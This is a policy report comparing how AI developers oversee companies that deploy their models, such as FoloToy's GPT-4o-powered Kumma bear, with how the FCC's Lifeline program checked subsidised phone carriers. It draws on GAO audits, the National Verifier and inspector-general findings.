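# Holding AI deployers to account when many companies distribute the same model: lessons from federal telecom subsidies

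## How AI models reach users through other companies, and how telecom subsidies work

An AI model often reaches the public inside a product that another company makes and sells. The company that trained the model sets conditions on its use, for instance that no product may expose minors to sexual content, but it relies on the seller to meet them and often cannot see whether the seller does. The US government has had a similar problem with telephone subsidies since 1985. It pays private phone companies to serve low-income households, and for most of that time it let those companies decide which households qualified. The audits, prosecutions and reforms that followed are a long public record of how such an arrangement goes wrong.

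### A teddy bear running on OpenAI's model

FoloToy, a company in Singapore, sells Kumma, a $99 stuffed bear with a speaker inside. When a child talks to the bear, it sends the speech over the internet to a large language model and speaks the model's reply. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought Kumma and three other AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report from the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy group. Kumma ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o, though its owner could choose other models on a web page. Kumma's guardrails held up less well than those of the other two toys that worked well enough to test. The bear gave advice on finding knives and matches, and it talked about sex at length, bringing up ideas that the testers had not mentioned.

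OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use its own chatbot. When PIRG asked about companies that put its models into toys, OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require those companies to "keep minors safe". OpenAI also said that it offers the companies some tools for detecting harmful content and monitors activity on its services. Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toymakers had to use the tools or whether they used them.

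Within days of the report, OpenAI said it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling the bear. About two weeks after the report, the bear was back on sale, according to an AFP story in Malay Mail (2025). Must Share News' *S'pore firm's AI teddy back on shelves after suspension* reported that FoloToy said it had spent a full week on a safety review, and that its website now listed Coze, a chatbot service from the Chinese company ByteDance, as the bear's AI.

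It is unclear whether OpenAI later restored FoloToy's access. Futurism asked both companies, and neither replied. FoloToy cites a PIRG retest that found the bear "better behaved". In 2026, PIRG noticed FoloToy advertising OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models, while OpenAI maintained that the company's access was still revoked. Landymore writes in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that FoloToy's advertising may have been false, or that the company may have opened a new account under another name or used one of the models that OpenAI lets anyone download. OpenAI would not clarify the matter.

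OpenAI is the *developer* here, the organisation that trains a model and sets the conditions for its use. FoloToy is a *deployer*, a company or body other than the developer that offers users the model or a product built on it. A *reseller* is a deployer that passes on access to the model itself, with or without the developer's permission. A firm that bought access to GPT-4o and sold that access to twenty toymakers would be a reseller, but FoloToy was not, because it sold a toy bear rather than access to the model.

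*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines a "downstream developer" as anyone who modifies another organisation's model by fine-tuning (training it further on new examples), scaffolding (wrapping it in software that extends what it can do) or some other technique. "Deployer" is a wider term that also covers companies that use a model unmodified, since such a company can still put a model meant for adults into a children's toy.

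### Four routes from developer to user

What a developer can do about a deployer depends mostly on the distribution channel, the route by which the model gets to the user.

The simplest route is the developer's own interface, usually an application programming interface (API). The deployer's software sends text to the developer's computers and receives the model's reply. Every request passes through machines that the developer controls, so the developer can scan the traffic, unless it has promised a customer not to. It can also add a filter, replace the model with a newer version or close the account. In a statement that Landymore quotes, OpenAI says that it runs classifiers, programs that sort text by category, to help keep its services from harming minors. But the developer does not see the product itself, and may not know that it is a toy bear unless someone tells it. A question about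 lighting a match reads much the same from a six-year-old as from a camper. The developer also does not see what the deployer's software does with the reply.

Some deployers get a model through a cloud platform rather than directly from its developer. Firms such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google host models in their own data centres and sell access to their business customers. The cloud company typically holds the customer's contract, billing details and usage records, and the developer sees only what the two companies have agreed to share, which may be little more than totals. The developer can supply a new version of the model or withdraw an old one, but it will usually need the cloud company's help to cut off a single deployer. This problem doesn't arise when the developer is also the cloud company, as Google is with its Gemini models. Outsiders have little information about how these agreements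 work in practice. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose and found that they were among their most opaque about how people use the models after release. The average score across all topics fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40.

Resellers make it even harder for the developer to tell who is using its model, because it sees only the reseller's account, which carries the mixed traffic of customers whose names it may not have. The developer can still change the model for all of them at once. But if one customer misbehaves, the developer has to persuade the reseller to act or cut off the reseller, along with every customer who did nothing wrong. A developer can write a flow-down clause into the contract, requiring the reseller to impose the same duties on its customers, but this does nothing about a reseller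 that never had permission to resell the model.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model. Anyone can run such an *open-weights* model on their own machines, without a connection that the developer could monitor. The developer can see roughly how many people downloaded the file. It can publish a better version, but it cannot alter or switch off existing copies, and a deployer can retrain its copy until it no longer refuses anything. Williams and colleagues therefore expect that downstream changes may carry more risk when the weights are public.

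Deployers can also move between routes. If Landymore's guesses about FoloToy include every possibility, the company either never returned to an OpenAI model, regained access directly from OpenAI under a new name, or downloaded an OpenAI model, which required no permission. A shopper looking at the company's toy bear couldn't tell which of these had happened.

### What can get lost on the way

The developer wants three things to stay intact when another company distributes its model. The first is *safety settings*, which are the filters, system instructions (standing orders that the model receives before the user speaks), age limits and refusal training that a deployer is supposed to leave in place. PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for the 2026 holiday season, and two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys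 Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The panda also listed ten places in the house to look for knives. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on. These results show that the protections failed, but not which company was responsible. The toymaker may have removed a filter or never switched one on, or the model's own refusal training may have failed. Williams and colleagues stress that a company can weaken a model's safety features unintentionally and may not know enough about the underlying model to notice.

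The *usage policy* is the developer's list of forbidden and conditional uses, which binds deployers by contract or licence. Google forbids deployers to use its AI in products for minors, but Landymore reports that PIRG found at least five AI toys online whose sellers claimed to use Gemini. Some sellers may have made the claim falsely because Gemini is well known. Any toy that does use Gemini breaks the policy even if its responses are suitable for children, and talking to the toy would not reveal the breach.

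*Data restrictions* limit what a deployer may collect, keep, share or train on. Some come from the developer's contract and some from law, in this case the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires a parent's consent before a company collects personal data online from a child under 13. In a March 2026 letter to the Federal Trade Commission, US senators cited PIRG's findings that toys misrepresented their data practices and in some instances failed to obtain consent (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). Common Sense Media, a group that reviews children's media, found that toy companies often share recordings and transcripts with third parties or use them to train AI. Murray and colleagues discovered that one of the toys they tested listened all the time when it joined a nearby conversation. They were lucky to find this out, because the way a toy sounds normally doesn't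 reveal whether it sends recordings to the wrong company.

### How the subsidies work

The US programs are based on the principle of "universal service", which holds that all Americans should have access to communications. The law requires every company that carries phone traffic between states to pay into the Universal Service Fund unless the regulator exempts it, and most add the cost to customers' bills as a separate line. Bagdoyan (2017) put the total at more than $100 billion over two decades in *Additional Action Needed to Address Significant Risks in FCC's Lifeline Program*, Senate testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

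The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes the rules. The Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), a private non-profit that the FCC chose and oversees, distributes the money. USAC pays the *carriers*, the companies approved to provide subsidised service, and the carriers deal with the public.

Lifeline matters most for this comparison because it subsidizes service for individual customers. A household qualifies if its income is at or below 135% of the federal poverty guidelines, or if a member takes part in a program such as Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes). The program reimburses carriers for the discounts they give, up to $9.25 a month for each subscriber with broadband or $5.25 for voice service alone, with a further $25 on Tribal lands. About 8.12 million subscribers were enrolled in June 2025, according to the FCC's *Lifeline and Link Up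 Reform and Modernization* (2026). If carriers received the full broadband rate for all of them, the program would pay about $75 million a month before the Tribal supplement.

USAC reimburses each carrier based on the carrier's own monthly claim for the subscribers on its books, after some checks, such as a search for people who have died. For most of Lifeline's history, the carrier also decided whether each subscriber was eligible. A carrier with 100,000 ineligible subscribers collects $925,000 a month for them at the broadband rate, and spends almost nothing to serve them if they never use their phones. The FCC has since moved the eligibility decision to a central system, the National Verifier, after audits found large numbers of subscribers whose eligibility nobody could confirm.

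Lifeline has resellers too. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 requires a subsidised carrier to use at least some of its own network equipment. The FCC began waiving that condition in 2005 and let in resellers of prepaid mobile service in 2008. In 2012 it waived the condition for every carrier that wanted to offer only Lifeline, provided the carrier met certain compliance and public safety obligations. A company with no network can therefore buy capacity wholesale, sign up households and claim the subsidy.

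This report occasionally mentions three other programs. E-Rate helps schools and libraries buy internet access and internal wiring. The High Cost program supports carriers that serve rural and other areas where networks are expensive to build. The Affordable Connectivity Program, which Congress funded separately, took up to $30 a month off most eligible households' internet bills until the money ran out in 2024.

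### The two structures side by side

| | Lifeline | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the conditions | The FCC, under laws passed by Congress | The developer, within whatever law applies |
| Who runs the system day to day | USAC | The developer, or a cloud platform |
| Who deals with the public | Carriers, more than 2,000 of them in 2017 | Deployers |
| Who sells on what another company runs | Carriers without their own network | Resellers |
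| What has to hold | The household qualifies and draws only one subsidy | Safety settings, usage policy and data restrictions stay intact |
| What a violator gains | Up to $9.25 a month per false subscriber | Sales in a forbidden market, savings on moderation, data to use or sell |
| Who bears the cost | Phone customers, through their bills | Users and anyone the product harms |

In both columns, the company best placed to notice a violation is the one that profits from it. Bagdoyan made this point about Lifeline, where carriers carried out key controls such as checking eligibility but might have a financial incentive to enrol as many customers as possible. A toymaker that wants its bear to keep a child talking has a similar conflict of interest.

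Williams and colleagues draw lessons about products that change hands from pharmaceuticals, aviation, chemicals and food. The comparison with telecom subsidies is this report's own, has no published source, and does not hold in several places.

USAC pays the carriers, so its simplest sanction is to stop paying, and every false claim it refuses saves the fund money. AI developers are instead paid by deployers, so a developer that suspends a deployer loses a customer. FoloToy was advertising a ByteDance service within about two weeks of being suspended by OpenAI, whereas a carrier that loses Lifeline has no rival federal fund to go to. FoloToy was presumably a small account, so its suspension is weak evidence of how a developer would treat a deployer that brings in a noticeable share of its revenue. Developers will probably be slower to suspend those deployers, though bad publicity and the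 risk of lawsuits give them reason to act quickly.

Lifeline eligibility is easier to check than an AI toy's behavior. A database can confirm whether a household is on Medicaid, but Murray and colleagues found that the toys did not always give the same answer to the same question, so any test of them is a sample. If a toy says something harmful in one conversation out of 200, a tester who holds 50 separate conversations with it has about a 78% chance of hearing nothing wrong, while a million conversations with children would produce around 5,000 harmful ones. The contrast has limits, though. Someone could record whether a deployer has switched on a filter, and Lifeline's checks have gaps too. The FCC's inspector general still wants carriers to report, with each claim, whether subscribers are using the service.

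The government can also prosecute a carrier that invents subscribers to obtain federal subsidy money, and people can go to prison for it. A developer relies mainly on its contract with the deployer. It can close an account or sue, but it cannot search an office or compel a witness to testify, and it may not know whom to sue if the deployer signed up under a false name. Deployers are also subject to the law regardless of any contract, which is why the senators wrote to the Federal Trade Commission about the toys. But a public authority has to take up the case, and the developer cannot force it to.

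The last difference is that nobody can recall model weights once people have downloaded them, whatever the licence says, whereas USAC can end payments to a carrier and a developer can close an API account. The remaining leverage then lies with companies further along the chain. *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Amazon began removing many AI toys and announced strict screening for new ones. A shop can remove a toy without knowing which model is inside or how it got there, but only if it stocks the toy, and FoloToy was selling Kumma from its own website.

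## What happened when phone companies checked their own customers

Before 2018, carriers usually decided whether their own applicants qualified for Lifeline by checking the applicants' paperwork, or a state benefits database if they had access to one. A developer that asks a toymaker to confirm that its bear has a content filter relies on the same kind of check. GAO tested the carriers' checks by reviewing their past decisions and by sending them fake applicants.

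### GAO's attempt to confirm the carriers' decisions

Bagdoyan presented the results of GAO's audit to the Senate in September 2017. The auditors took the list of Lifeline subscribers from November 2014 and picked out those recorded as qualifying through Medicaid, food assistance or Supplemental Security Income, which pays cash to people with low incomes who are old or disabled. They then looked for these subscribers in the benefit programs' own records, using Medicaid data from six states, food assistance data from five, and nationwide Supplemental Security Income data. They checked 3,474,672 subscribers and could not confirm that 1,234,929 of them (about 36%) were in the program recorded for them.

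If carriers claimed $9.25 a month for each of those people, the fund was paying $11.4 million a month, or $137 million a year, for subscribers whose eligibility GAO could not confirm. GAO couldn't tell whether they did, because USAC pays carriers based on their claims, and the list shows only who has enrolled.

An unconfirmed subscriber may still be eligible. A carrier may have mistyped a date of birth, or recorded Medicaid for a household that qualified through its income. A household can also qualify through a child's benefits, which a search for the parent could miss. GAO tried to allow for such problems by matching records leniently. For food assistance, it compared first name, last name, date of birth, address and the last four digits of the Social Security number. It required only four of the five to agree and accepted similar spellings. The Medicaid records contained no names, so GAO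 accepted anyone with the right birth date, last four digits and ZIP code. Bagdoyan notes that this leniency may have hidden some ineligible people. But the Medicaid rule could also miss eligible people, since a patient who had moved to a new ZIP code and updated the address in only one of the two records would fail to match.

GAO called its results illustrative and did not extend them to Lifeline as a whole. The 36% is therefore a better measure of how often an auditor with access to the benefit records could not reproduce the carrier's decision, and a poor estimate of fraud. Even so, a mismatch that frequent is a serious problem for a program that relied on carriers' decisions.

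The undercover tests avoid the problem of interpretation because GAO knew that none of its applicants qualified. Its investigators sent 21 applications with false details and forged documents to 19 carriers, and 12 of the carriers approved them. Not every refusal meant that the carrier had spotted the forgery. One carrier rejected an application for eraser marks on the signature, although GAO had applied through the carrier's website and signed nothing by hand. The sample is also so small that, even if GAO had picked the 19 carriers at random, the true share that would approve a fake applicant could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

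A GAO investigator also applied for a job at a company that enrols people in Lifeline. The company hired the investigator without an interview, a background check or a meeting with anyone there. The investigator then used forged documents to enrol two people who did not exist, and the company paid for both enrolments. This was only one company, but it had no independent check between the person who invented the customers and the person who approved them.

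### Why the checks were so weak

An obvious cause was that carriers made money by approving people. Some carriers passed this incentive on by paying outside agents a commission for each person they enrolled. In April 2016 the FCC proposed fining one carrier about $51 million, partly because its sales agents had allegedly enrolled tens of thousands of ineligible and duplicate subscribers on purpose.

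The FCC also knew little about who was doing the checking. More than 2,000 carriers wrote their own application forms, trained their own employees and subcontractors, and approved or rejected millions of applicants. Some handed enrolment to call centres, including some overseas. FCC officials told GAO that neither they nor USAC tracked which carriers did this. So the FCC could not check whether the call centres followed its rules. An AI developer has the same problem when it lets a reseller vet its own customers and the reseller outsources the vetting.

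Some failures had more innocent causes. Not every state had a benefits database that carriers could search, and some carriers that GAO spoke to did not know about databases they might have used. A carrier in either position could only judge whether a document looked genuine. Moving the decision from carriers to an official with no stake in the answer would deal with the temptation, but the official would still need records to check against.

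### From a duplicate check to the National Verifier

The FCC first tried to stop people from drawing the subsidy more than once. In 2012 it set up a national subscriber database, completed in 2014, that helps carriers check whether an applicant already has Lifeline service from another company. The database can show that a person appears twice, but not whether that person is on Medicaid. GAO drew its 1.2 million unconfirmed subscribers from this database.

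Bagdoyan reports that in June 2015 the FCC required carriers to keep the documents they used to establish eligibility. An auditor could then review a carrier's decision and see what it had relied on. The rule offers limited protection against forgery, because the document on file may itself be forged, and to find out, the auditor has to ask the agency that supposedly issued it.

The FCC went further in 2016 and ordered the creation of the National Verifier, which moved eligibility decisions from the carriers to USAC. USAC introduced the system in stages from June 2018, and it was mandatory in almost every state by June 2020. In 2019, the FCC also banned commissions based on enrolments and codified a requirement that enrolment agents register.

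GAO's *FCC Has Implemented the Lifeline National Verifier but Should Improve Consumer Awareness* (2021) describes how the system works. People apply online, alone or with a carrier's help, or by mail. The Verifier checks the applicant's identity, address, benefits and any existing Lifeline subscription against the databases it can reach. If everything matches, it approves the application automatically, and the applicant has 90 days to sign up with a carrier. If not, the applicant has 45 days to send in documents, which USAC's staff review by hand.

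People who already had Lifeline went through a similar check. If the databases could not confirm their eligibility, USAC first asked the carrier for the documents it had on file. If those were inadequate or late, USAC or the carrier contacted the subscriber, who had 60 days to send proof or lose the subsidy. USAC, which earned no subsidy from these subscribers, therefore reviewed the carriers' earlier decisions.

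The FCC's *Improper Payments Compliance Report FY2024* says the Verifier has helped to reduce improper payments significantly, including those for ineligible, dead and duplicate subscribers. The FCC is judging its own system, but the claim is plausible because a salesperson can no longer approve a forged letter. Repeating GAO's 2014 match on current subscribers would better show how much the Verifier has achieved.

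### Eligible people who did not get through

By November 2020 the Verifier had automated links to benefit databases in only 20 of 56 states (GAO counts five territories and the District of Columbia as states). According to USAC, carriers had been able to consult state benefits data in about 20 states before the Verifier existed. So USAC had taken over deciding who qualified without gaining access to state records in many more places. It also had links to two federal databases, for public housing and Medicaid. The Medicaid link was valuable because nearly 80% of subscribers had historically qualified through either Medicaid or food assistance. But 60% of subscribers lived in the 36 states without a state link, where anyone relying on food assistance to qualify had to send in documents.

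Between June 2018 and June 2020, 74% of new applicants passed the Verifier's eligibility check in states with at least one state database link, compared with 61% in states with none. GAO found that people in the two groups of states were equally likely to meet the requirements. If the missing links explain the whole gap, about 13 of every 100 applicants in the unlinked states failed because the Verifier had no access to a record that would have got them approved in a linked state.

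More than two-thirds of applicants who went into manual review did not complete their applications. Some presumably knew they did not qualify and gave up when USAC asked for proof, in which case the check worked as intended. GAO thought the difficulty of the process had probably driven away eligible people as well, but the FCC did not collect complete information about applicants' experience, so it had no good way to tell the two groups apart.

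Lifeline lost more than 2.3 million subscribers, or 24.4%, in the two years when USAC was introducing the Verifier. FCC officials told GAO that the system may have contributed, but they also attributed the decline to other rule changes and to efforts to remove ineligible people. Enrolment had been falling since 2012, when it exceeded 17 million, so the Verifier was probably not the only cause. Still, only a quarter of the 33.2 million eligible households took part in Lifeline in 2020. An audit that measured only wrongful approvals would either count discouraged applicants as successes or leave them out.

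### Dead subscribers in three states

In 2012 the FCC let states stay out of the duplicate database if their own checks were at least as robust. California, Oregon and Texas were still outside it when the Verifier arrived, and the FCC let them keep deciding eligibility too. In these *opt-out states*, a state agency or its contractor decides who is eligible, so carriers do not judge their own customers there either. USAC receives the states' subscriber files and reviews a sample of their decisions.

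On January 26, 2026, the FCC's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, published an advisory on the three states. It reported that carriers had received nearly $5 million for 116,808 people who had died. The table adds percentages to the breakdown in RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2026).

| When the person died | Subscribers | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| After enrolling | 77,446 | 66% |
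| Before enrolling | 16,774 | 14% |
| Unclear whether before or after enrolling | 22,588 | 19% |

People in the first row enrolled legitimately, but nobody removed them promptly. Carriers kept claiming subsidies for them for more than four months on average, and in some cases for more than four years. The second row is harder to excuse, because a dead person cannot apply for a phone. Either someone used that person's identity or one of the records was wrong. One carrier claimed a subsidy for a new customer who had died nearly five years earlier. If everyone in the third row also died before enrolling, the number of such cases rises to 39,362, about a third of the total.

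The payments were small. They totalled nearly $5 million for 116,808 people, or about $43 each, equal to between four and five months at the full broadband rate. They averaged about $1 million a year over the period the advisory covered, December 2020 to September 2025, in a program that cost about $943 million in 2024. Duplicate enrolments attracted less attention but cost slightly more, at $5.5 million, according to Route Fifty's *FCC could tighten federal Lifeline program rules* (2026). RealClearInvestigations reports that in more than 1,000 cases, carriers in two states claimed for the same dead person at the same time.

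These figures cannot show how many living subscribers were ineligible, which was the main question in GAO's 2017 study. Death is one of the easier things to check because governments keep records of deaths. A state could remove every dead subscriber on time and still be paying for thousands of households that earn too much to qualify.

The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, described the payments as "scams". The headline of the FCC's *Carr Proposes New Reforms to Ensure that Only Living and Lawful Americans* (2026) referred to "hundreds of thousands" of dead people "every year". The advisory's total was about 117,000 over nearly five years, and about two-thirds of them were alive when they enrolled.

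California accounted for nearly 95,000 of the dead subscribers, Texas for 20,000 and Oregon for 2,200, according to The Washington Times (2026). California's Public Utilities Commission, which ran the state's checks, objected to the FCC's account. Community Networks' *Critics Say Trump Administration Lifeline 'Reforms' Will Harm Most Vulnerable* quotes the commission as saying "That's not fraud" about people who die while enrolled. The commission argued that the vast majority of the Californians in the advisory had been eligible and alive when they enrolled, and that most of the improper payments came from the delay between a death and the closing of the account.

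The combined figures for the three states mostly support California on this point, since at least 66% of the people, and perhaps as many as 86%, died after enrolling. But although some delay is inevitable, four months is long. The commission's explanation also doesn't account for the people who were enrolled after they died.

Oregon gave a more detailed answer in a filing covered by Broadband Breakfast's *Oregon Pushes Back on Lifeline Fraud Findings* (2026). The state's regulator said it had already removed 1,014 of its 2,220 dead subscribers before the federal review, and would have removed another 314 sooner if the FCC had not suspended its recertification and usage rules during the COVID-19 pandemic. The regulator had been receiving death records quarterly, which it said caused an average delay of about 11 days, and it was switching to daily updates. An 11-day delay cannot explain an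 average of more than four months, but Oregon had only about 2% of the cases, so that average mostly describes California and Texas.

Oregon also disputed how many people had been signed up after they died. Federal investigators counted 21 in the state, while Oregon found one. Oregon attributed the difference to mismatches between its own records and federal sources such as the Treasury's Do Not Pay system, which agencies use to screen payments. If Oregon is right, the federal list wrongly classed 20 of the 21. That would be a reason to recheck the 16,774 cases, though little can be inferred about the error rate in the other two states from a dispute about 21 people.

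The more serious weakness of the advisory, as evidence against state checks, is that it covered only the states that ran their own. Oregon's regulator argued that other states might have similar problems that nobody had analysed in the same way. Without a count of dead subscribers under the National Verifier, the advisory cannot show that California did worse than it would have under the federal system. The states were also not solely responsible for the mistakes. USAC runs its own check for deaths each month before it pays the carriers, and the FCC acknowledges the Inspector General's finding that this check missed some of the dead subscribers too.

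### How California lost its exemption

The FCC ended California's exemption in an order of November 20, 2025, two months before the advisory. The order was based on grounds other than the dead subscribers, which press accounts sometimes give as the reason.

The main one was an October 2025 California law that barred the state's utilities commission from giving Lifeline applicants' information to the federal government without a subpoena or warrant, and from requiring any part of a Social Security number. The FCC concluded that it could no longer verify carriers' claims in California or review the state's decisions. It also thought that without the last four digits of the number, the state could not reliably tell apart two people with the same name and birth date.

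The FCC gave California's record as a separate reason. Since 2019, federal rules had required existing subscribers to show proof of eligibility at their annual renewal if a database had once confirmed them but could no longer find them. California kept accepting these subscribers' own word until August 2025. It had also taken 18 months to let people qualify through a federal veterans' pension, and the delay kept some eligible veterans out.

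The commission asked the FCC to reconsider in December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *California Regulator Asks FCC to Reverse Course on Lifeline Revocation*, the commission denied that the new law prevented it from complying and complained of an abrupt change that would harm 1.77 million subscribers and 39 carriers. Whoever is right about the law, the FCC's concern was reasonable, because it could accept California's decisions only as long as it could inspect them. A developer that lets a cloud platform vet deployers depends on the platform in the same way, and it should settle in advance what happens if the platform stops sharing its records.

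California applicants had to use the National Verifier from February 1, 2026. The FCC then ordered a recheck, planned to begin in August, of existing subscribers whom the state had approved. According to USAC's *California Subscribers Continued Eligibility Slated for August* (2026), anyone whom the databases could not confirm would have to send in documents. Subscribers would have 60 days to finish instead of the usual 30, and those who did not would lose the subsidy, though they could reapply. Many applicants abandoned manual review between 2018 and 2020, so the recheck could remove many eligible Californians as well as subscribers who have died.

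In February 2026 the FCC asked for comments on ending the exemptions for Oregon and Texas, and a Senate bill, the No Lifeline for Dead People Act, would end them. A single system would make it easier to catch people who enrol in two states, and carriers would have only one procedure to learn.

State regulators, however, can investigate carriers that the FCC has missed. In *Bridging the Digital Divide for Low-Income Consumers* (2019), the FCC credited Oregon's regulator with first uncovering an apparent violation of the rule against claiming for unused service. States may also have better data. Keith (2026), in *Oregon Purging Dead from Lifeline Rolls*, reports that Oregon has since compared all its subscribers with the state's death records using full nine-digit Social Security numbers. The federal application collects only the last four digits, and the FCC is still considering whether to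 ask for all nine. A federal check with access to state records would probably be better than either system alone.

Even FCC commissioners disagree about how much more to ask of applicants. Commissioner Anna Gomez partly dissented from the February proposal. In Telecompetitor's *FCC proposes rules to stop fraudulent Lifeline support in certain states*, she points out that the Inspector General's recommendations dealt with dead and duplicate subscribers and did not call for further burdens on consumers.

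### What carriers still have to answer for

Carriers remained responsible for eligibility decisions after USAC took them over. A carrier's officer must still certify that the company has procedures to ensure its subscribers are eligible. The FCC's Enforcement Bureau warned in 2019 that neither the Verifier nor the duplicate database gives carriers a "safe harbor". Denying them one discourages carriers from submitting false information and then blaming the Verifier for the result. But it would be unfair to a carrier that had no means of spotting an eligibility mistake.

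Carriers have difficulty checking for duplicate subsidies. Lifeline allows one discount per household, but several households can share an address if they keep their finances separate, as in a shelter. Carriers must make a reasonable check for duplicates. According to the FCC, their trade association has complained that the database does not show them how many discounts other carriers provide at the same address. A carrier might see two of its own subscribers at an address and not know about six more with its competitors. The FCC has asked whether to reveal the total, and how to stop carriers from misusing it.

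Carriers still submit the monthly claims, so they can claim falsely even when the eligibility decision was correct. In October 2026 the FCC proposed fines of more than $10 million against two carriers under common ownership, AirVoice Wireless and TAG Mobility, for apparently claiming several times for the same subscribers (Keith, 2026, *FCC Proposes More Than $10 Million in Lifeline Fines*). A carrier can also sign up a real, eligible person who never agreed to it. No benefits database would reveal this, and the Inspector General wants households to confirm new enrolments and transfers themselves, for instance by replying to a text message.

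An AI developer could take over some checks from its deployers in much the same way. If a filter runs on the developer's own machines, the developer can see whether it is on without asking the toymaker. It would be harder to tell whether a product is meant for children, because there is no equivalent of the Medicaid rolls for toys. The developer would have to ask for documents or look at the product, and small deployers with legitimate products might abandon their applications, as many Lifeline applicants did. To find out whether this was happening, the developer would have to count abandoned applications and follow up on a sample of them.

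## Deciding who may deploy a model and keeping track of them

Landymore raised the possibility that FoloToy returned to OpenAI under another name. A developer can rule that out only if it finds out who is behind an account when it opens one. Lifeline has long had an admission procedure for carriers, and its steps would suit AI deployers too:

1. Identify the company and the people who own and control it.
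2. Record what it intends to offer, and to whom.
3. Approve a written plan for following the rules.
4. Register the agents and resellers who act for it.
5. Repeat the approval when the owner or the product changes.

### What a carrier has to file

A carrier needs approval from a state regulator, or from the FCC where the state has no authority over it, before it can claim Lifeline money. Since 2012, a carrier without its own network has also needed the FCC to approve a *compliance plan*, a document that explains how it will obey the program's rules. The FCC listed the six required parts in its February 2026 notice:

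1. Information about the carrier and the Lifeline plans it intends to offer, with evidence that it has the money and technical ability to provide them.
2. Details of its current services, including where it offers them and on what terms.
3. How it will follow the rules on subscribers' eligibility.
4. How it will meet the public safety conditions, such as access to 911.
5. How it will follow the rules on marketing and disclosure.
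6. Its procedures for preventing misuse of Lifeline funds.

For the first part, the FCC considers how long the carrier has been in business, whether it has customers outside Lifeline, whether it would depend entirely on subsidies and whether any state has taken action against it. A reviewer can look up these facts. The last four parts are explanations, which a carrier can write well even if it doesn't intend to act on them.

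In August 2012 the FCC approved five companies' plans in a single notice (cited in IM Telecom 2018). One of them, Q Link Wireless, pleaded guilty in 2024 to defrauding Lifeline. In July 2026 the FCC barred another, IM Telecom, from enrolling new customers. In October 2026 it proposed fining two carriers, including a third company from the notice, TAG Mobile. Both carriers call the penalties "grossly disproportionate" and want the FCC to withdraw them, according to Law360's *Lifeline Providers Call On FCC To Withdraw Floated $10M Fine*.

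The FCC has approved compliance plans for other carriers too, and a company can change hands after its approval, so three out of five is not the plans' failure rate. But Q Link's case suggests that a second reviewer can help. Illinois's regulator refused to admit the company in May 2019, nearly seven years after the FCC approved its plan. Illinois had complained of Q Link's "inability to provide accurate, consistent and reliable information", and the FCC later cited the refusal as an example of good state oversight.

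The International Center for Law & Economics, a research center that generally favours light regulation of telecoms, told the FCC that compliance plans had not reliably detected or deterred systemic fraud. It agreed that carriers without their own networks deserve more scrutiny.

The FCC also believes that these carriers account for a disproportionate share of Lifeline's problems. But its own list of cases includes a large one involving Sprint, which it counts as a carrier with its own network. In 2020, T-Mobile agreed to pay $200 million over Sprint's Lifeline claims. Q Link, a reseller, and its owner agreed to pay a little over $110 million. A rule that demands plans only from resellers would have missed the larger Sprint case, so an AI developer should be wary of exempting big, established deployers.

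### What the FCC may add

In the February 2026 notice, the FCC asked what else a compliance plan should contain. Many of its questions concern other companies. It asked whether a carrier should name every outside firm that helps it provide Lifeline service and explain what each one does, and whether it should name the wholesalers whose networks it uses and attach the contracts.

The FCC also asked whether a plan should have to describe senior officers' experience and disclose any criminal charges or fraud investigations, and whether the carrier should need a compliance officer who certifies that it follows the rules. It asked about minimum training for employees, training and monitoring for agents hired by a contractor, and an annual audit. It is also considering a bank guarantee, so that it could recover money from a carrier with few assets.

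None of these proposals was in force by the summer of 2026. The public comment period ended on June 2, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Universal Service Fund’s Lifeline Program and High Cost Program* describes them as still under consideration. An FCC order of July 1 also treats them as undecided.

The most useful additions are probably those that a reviewer could check against someone else's records. Courts keep records of criminal charges, and a wholesaler knows which carriers it supplies. A description of a training course is less useful because it doesn't show whether anyone took the course or learned from it. Likewise, an AI developer would learn little from a toymaker's promise to train its staff, but it could easily confirm which cloud platform hosts the model and the toymaker's account number there, provided the platform cooperates.

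### When the company changes hands

Approval applies to a particular company under particular owners. In April 2025, the FCC reminded carriers that they must get an amended plan approved before any material change of ownership or control takes effect.

In 2018, IM Telecom asked the FCC to amend its plan because KonaTel was taking it over, and it also rewrote the whole plan to reflect current rules. KonaTel then agreed to sell IM Telecom to Excess Telecom. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC to Migrate Subs Off Major Lifeline Provider*, Excess acquired 49% in 2024, and the FCC had still not approved the sale in July 2026. By then the FCC was accusing IM Telecom of apparently changing control without permission, although its statement did not name the transaction.

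Whether a buyer with 49% of a company controls it can depend on who appoints the managers, who lends the money and whether the buyer has a right to the remaining shares. Excess Telecom's website described it as a distributor that helps people sign up for Lifeline, with IM Telecom providing the service. A register that recorded Excess only as a distributor would have left out its stake in IM Telecom.

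In September 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, barred sales to companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries where it does not offer its products, such as China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates, so it covers those firms' majority-owned subsidiaries in permitted countries. A 49% stake falls below the threshold, but Anthropic described its concern as control, so it could presumably still refuse such a customer if it knew about the stake. A developer that asks about ownership only at sign-up will also miss any later sale of the customer.

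### Registering agents and consultants

Many carriers leave enrolment to outside agents, and GAO's investigator got such a job without an interview. To make these agents traceable, the FCC's 2019 reforms require them to register in the Representative Accountability Database, which USAC runs. The reforms also bar carriers from paying employees or agents according to the number of applications or enrolments they bring in. Both rules took effect in early 2020.

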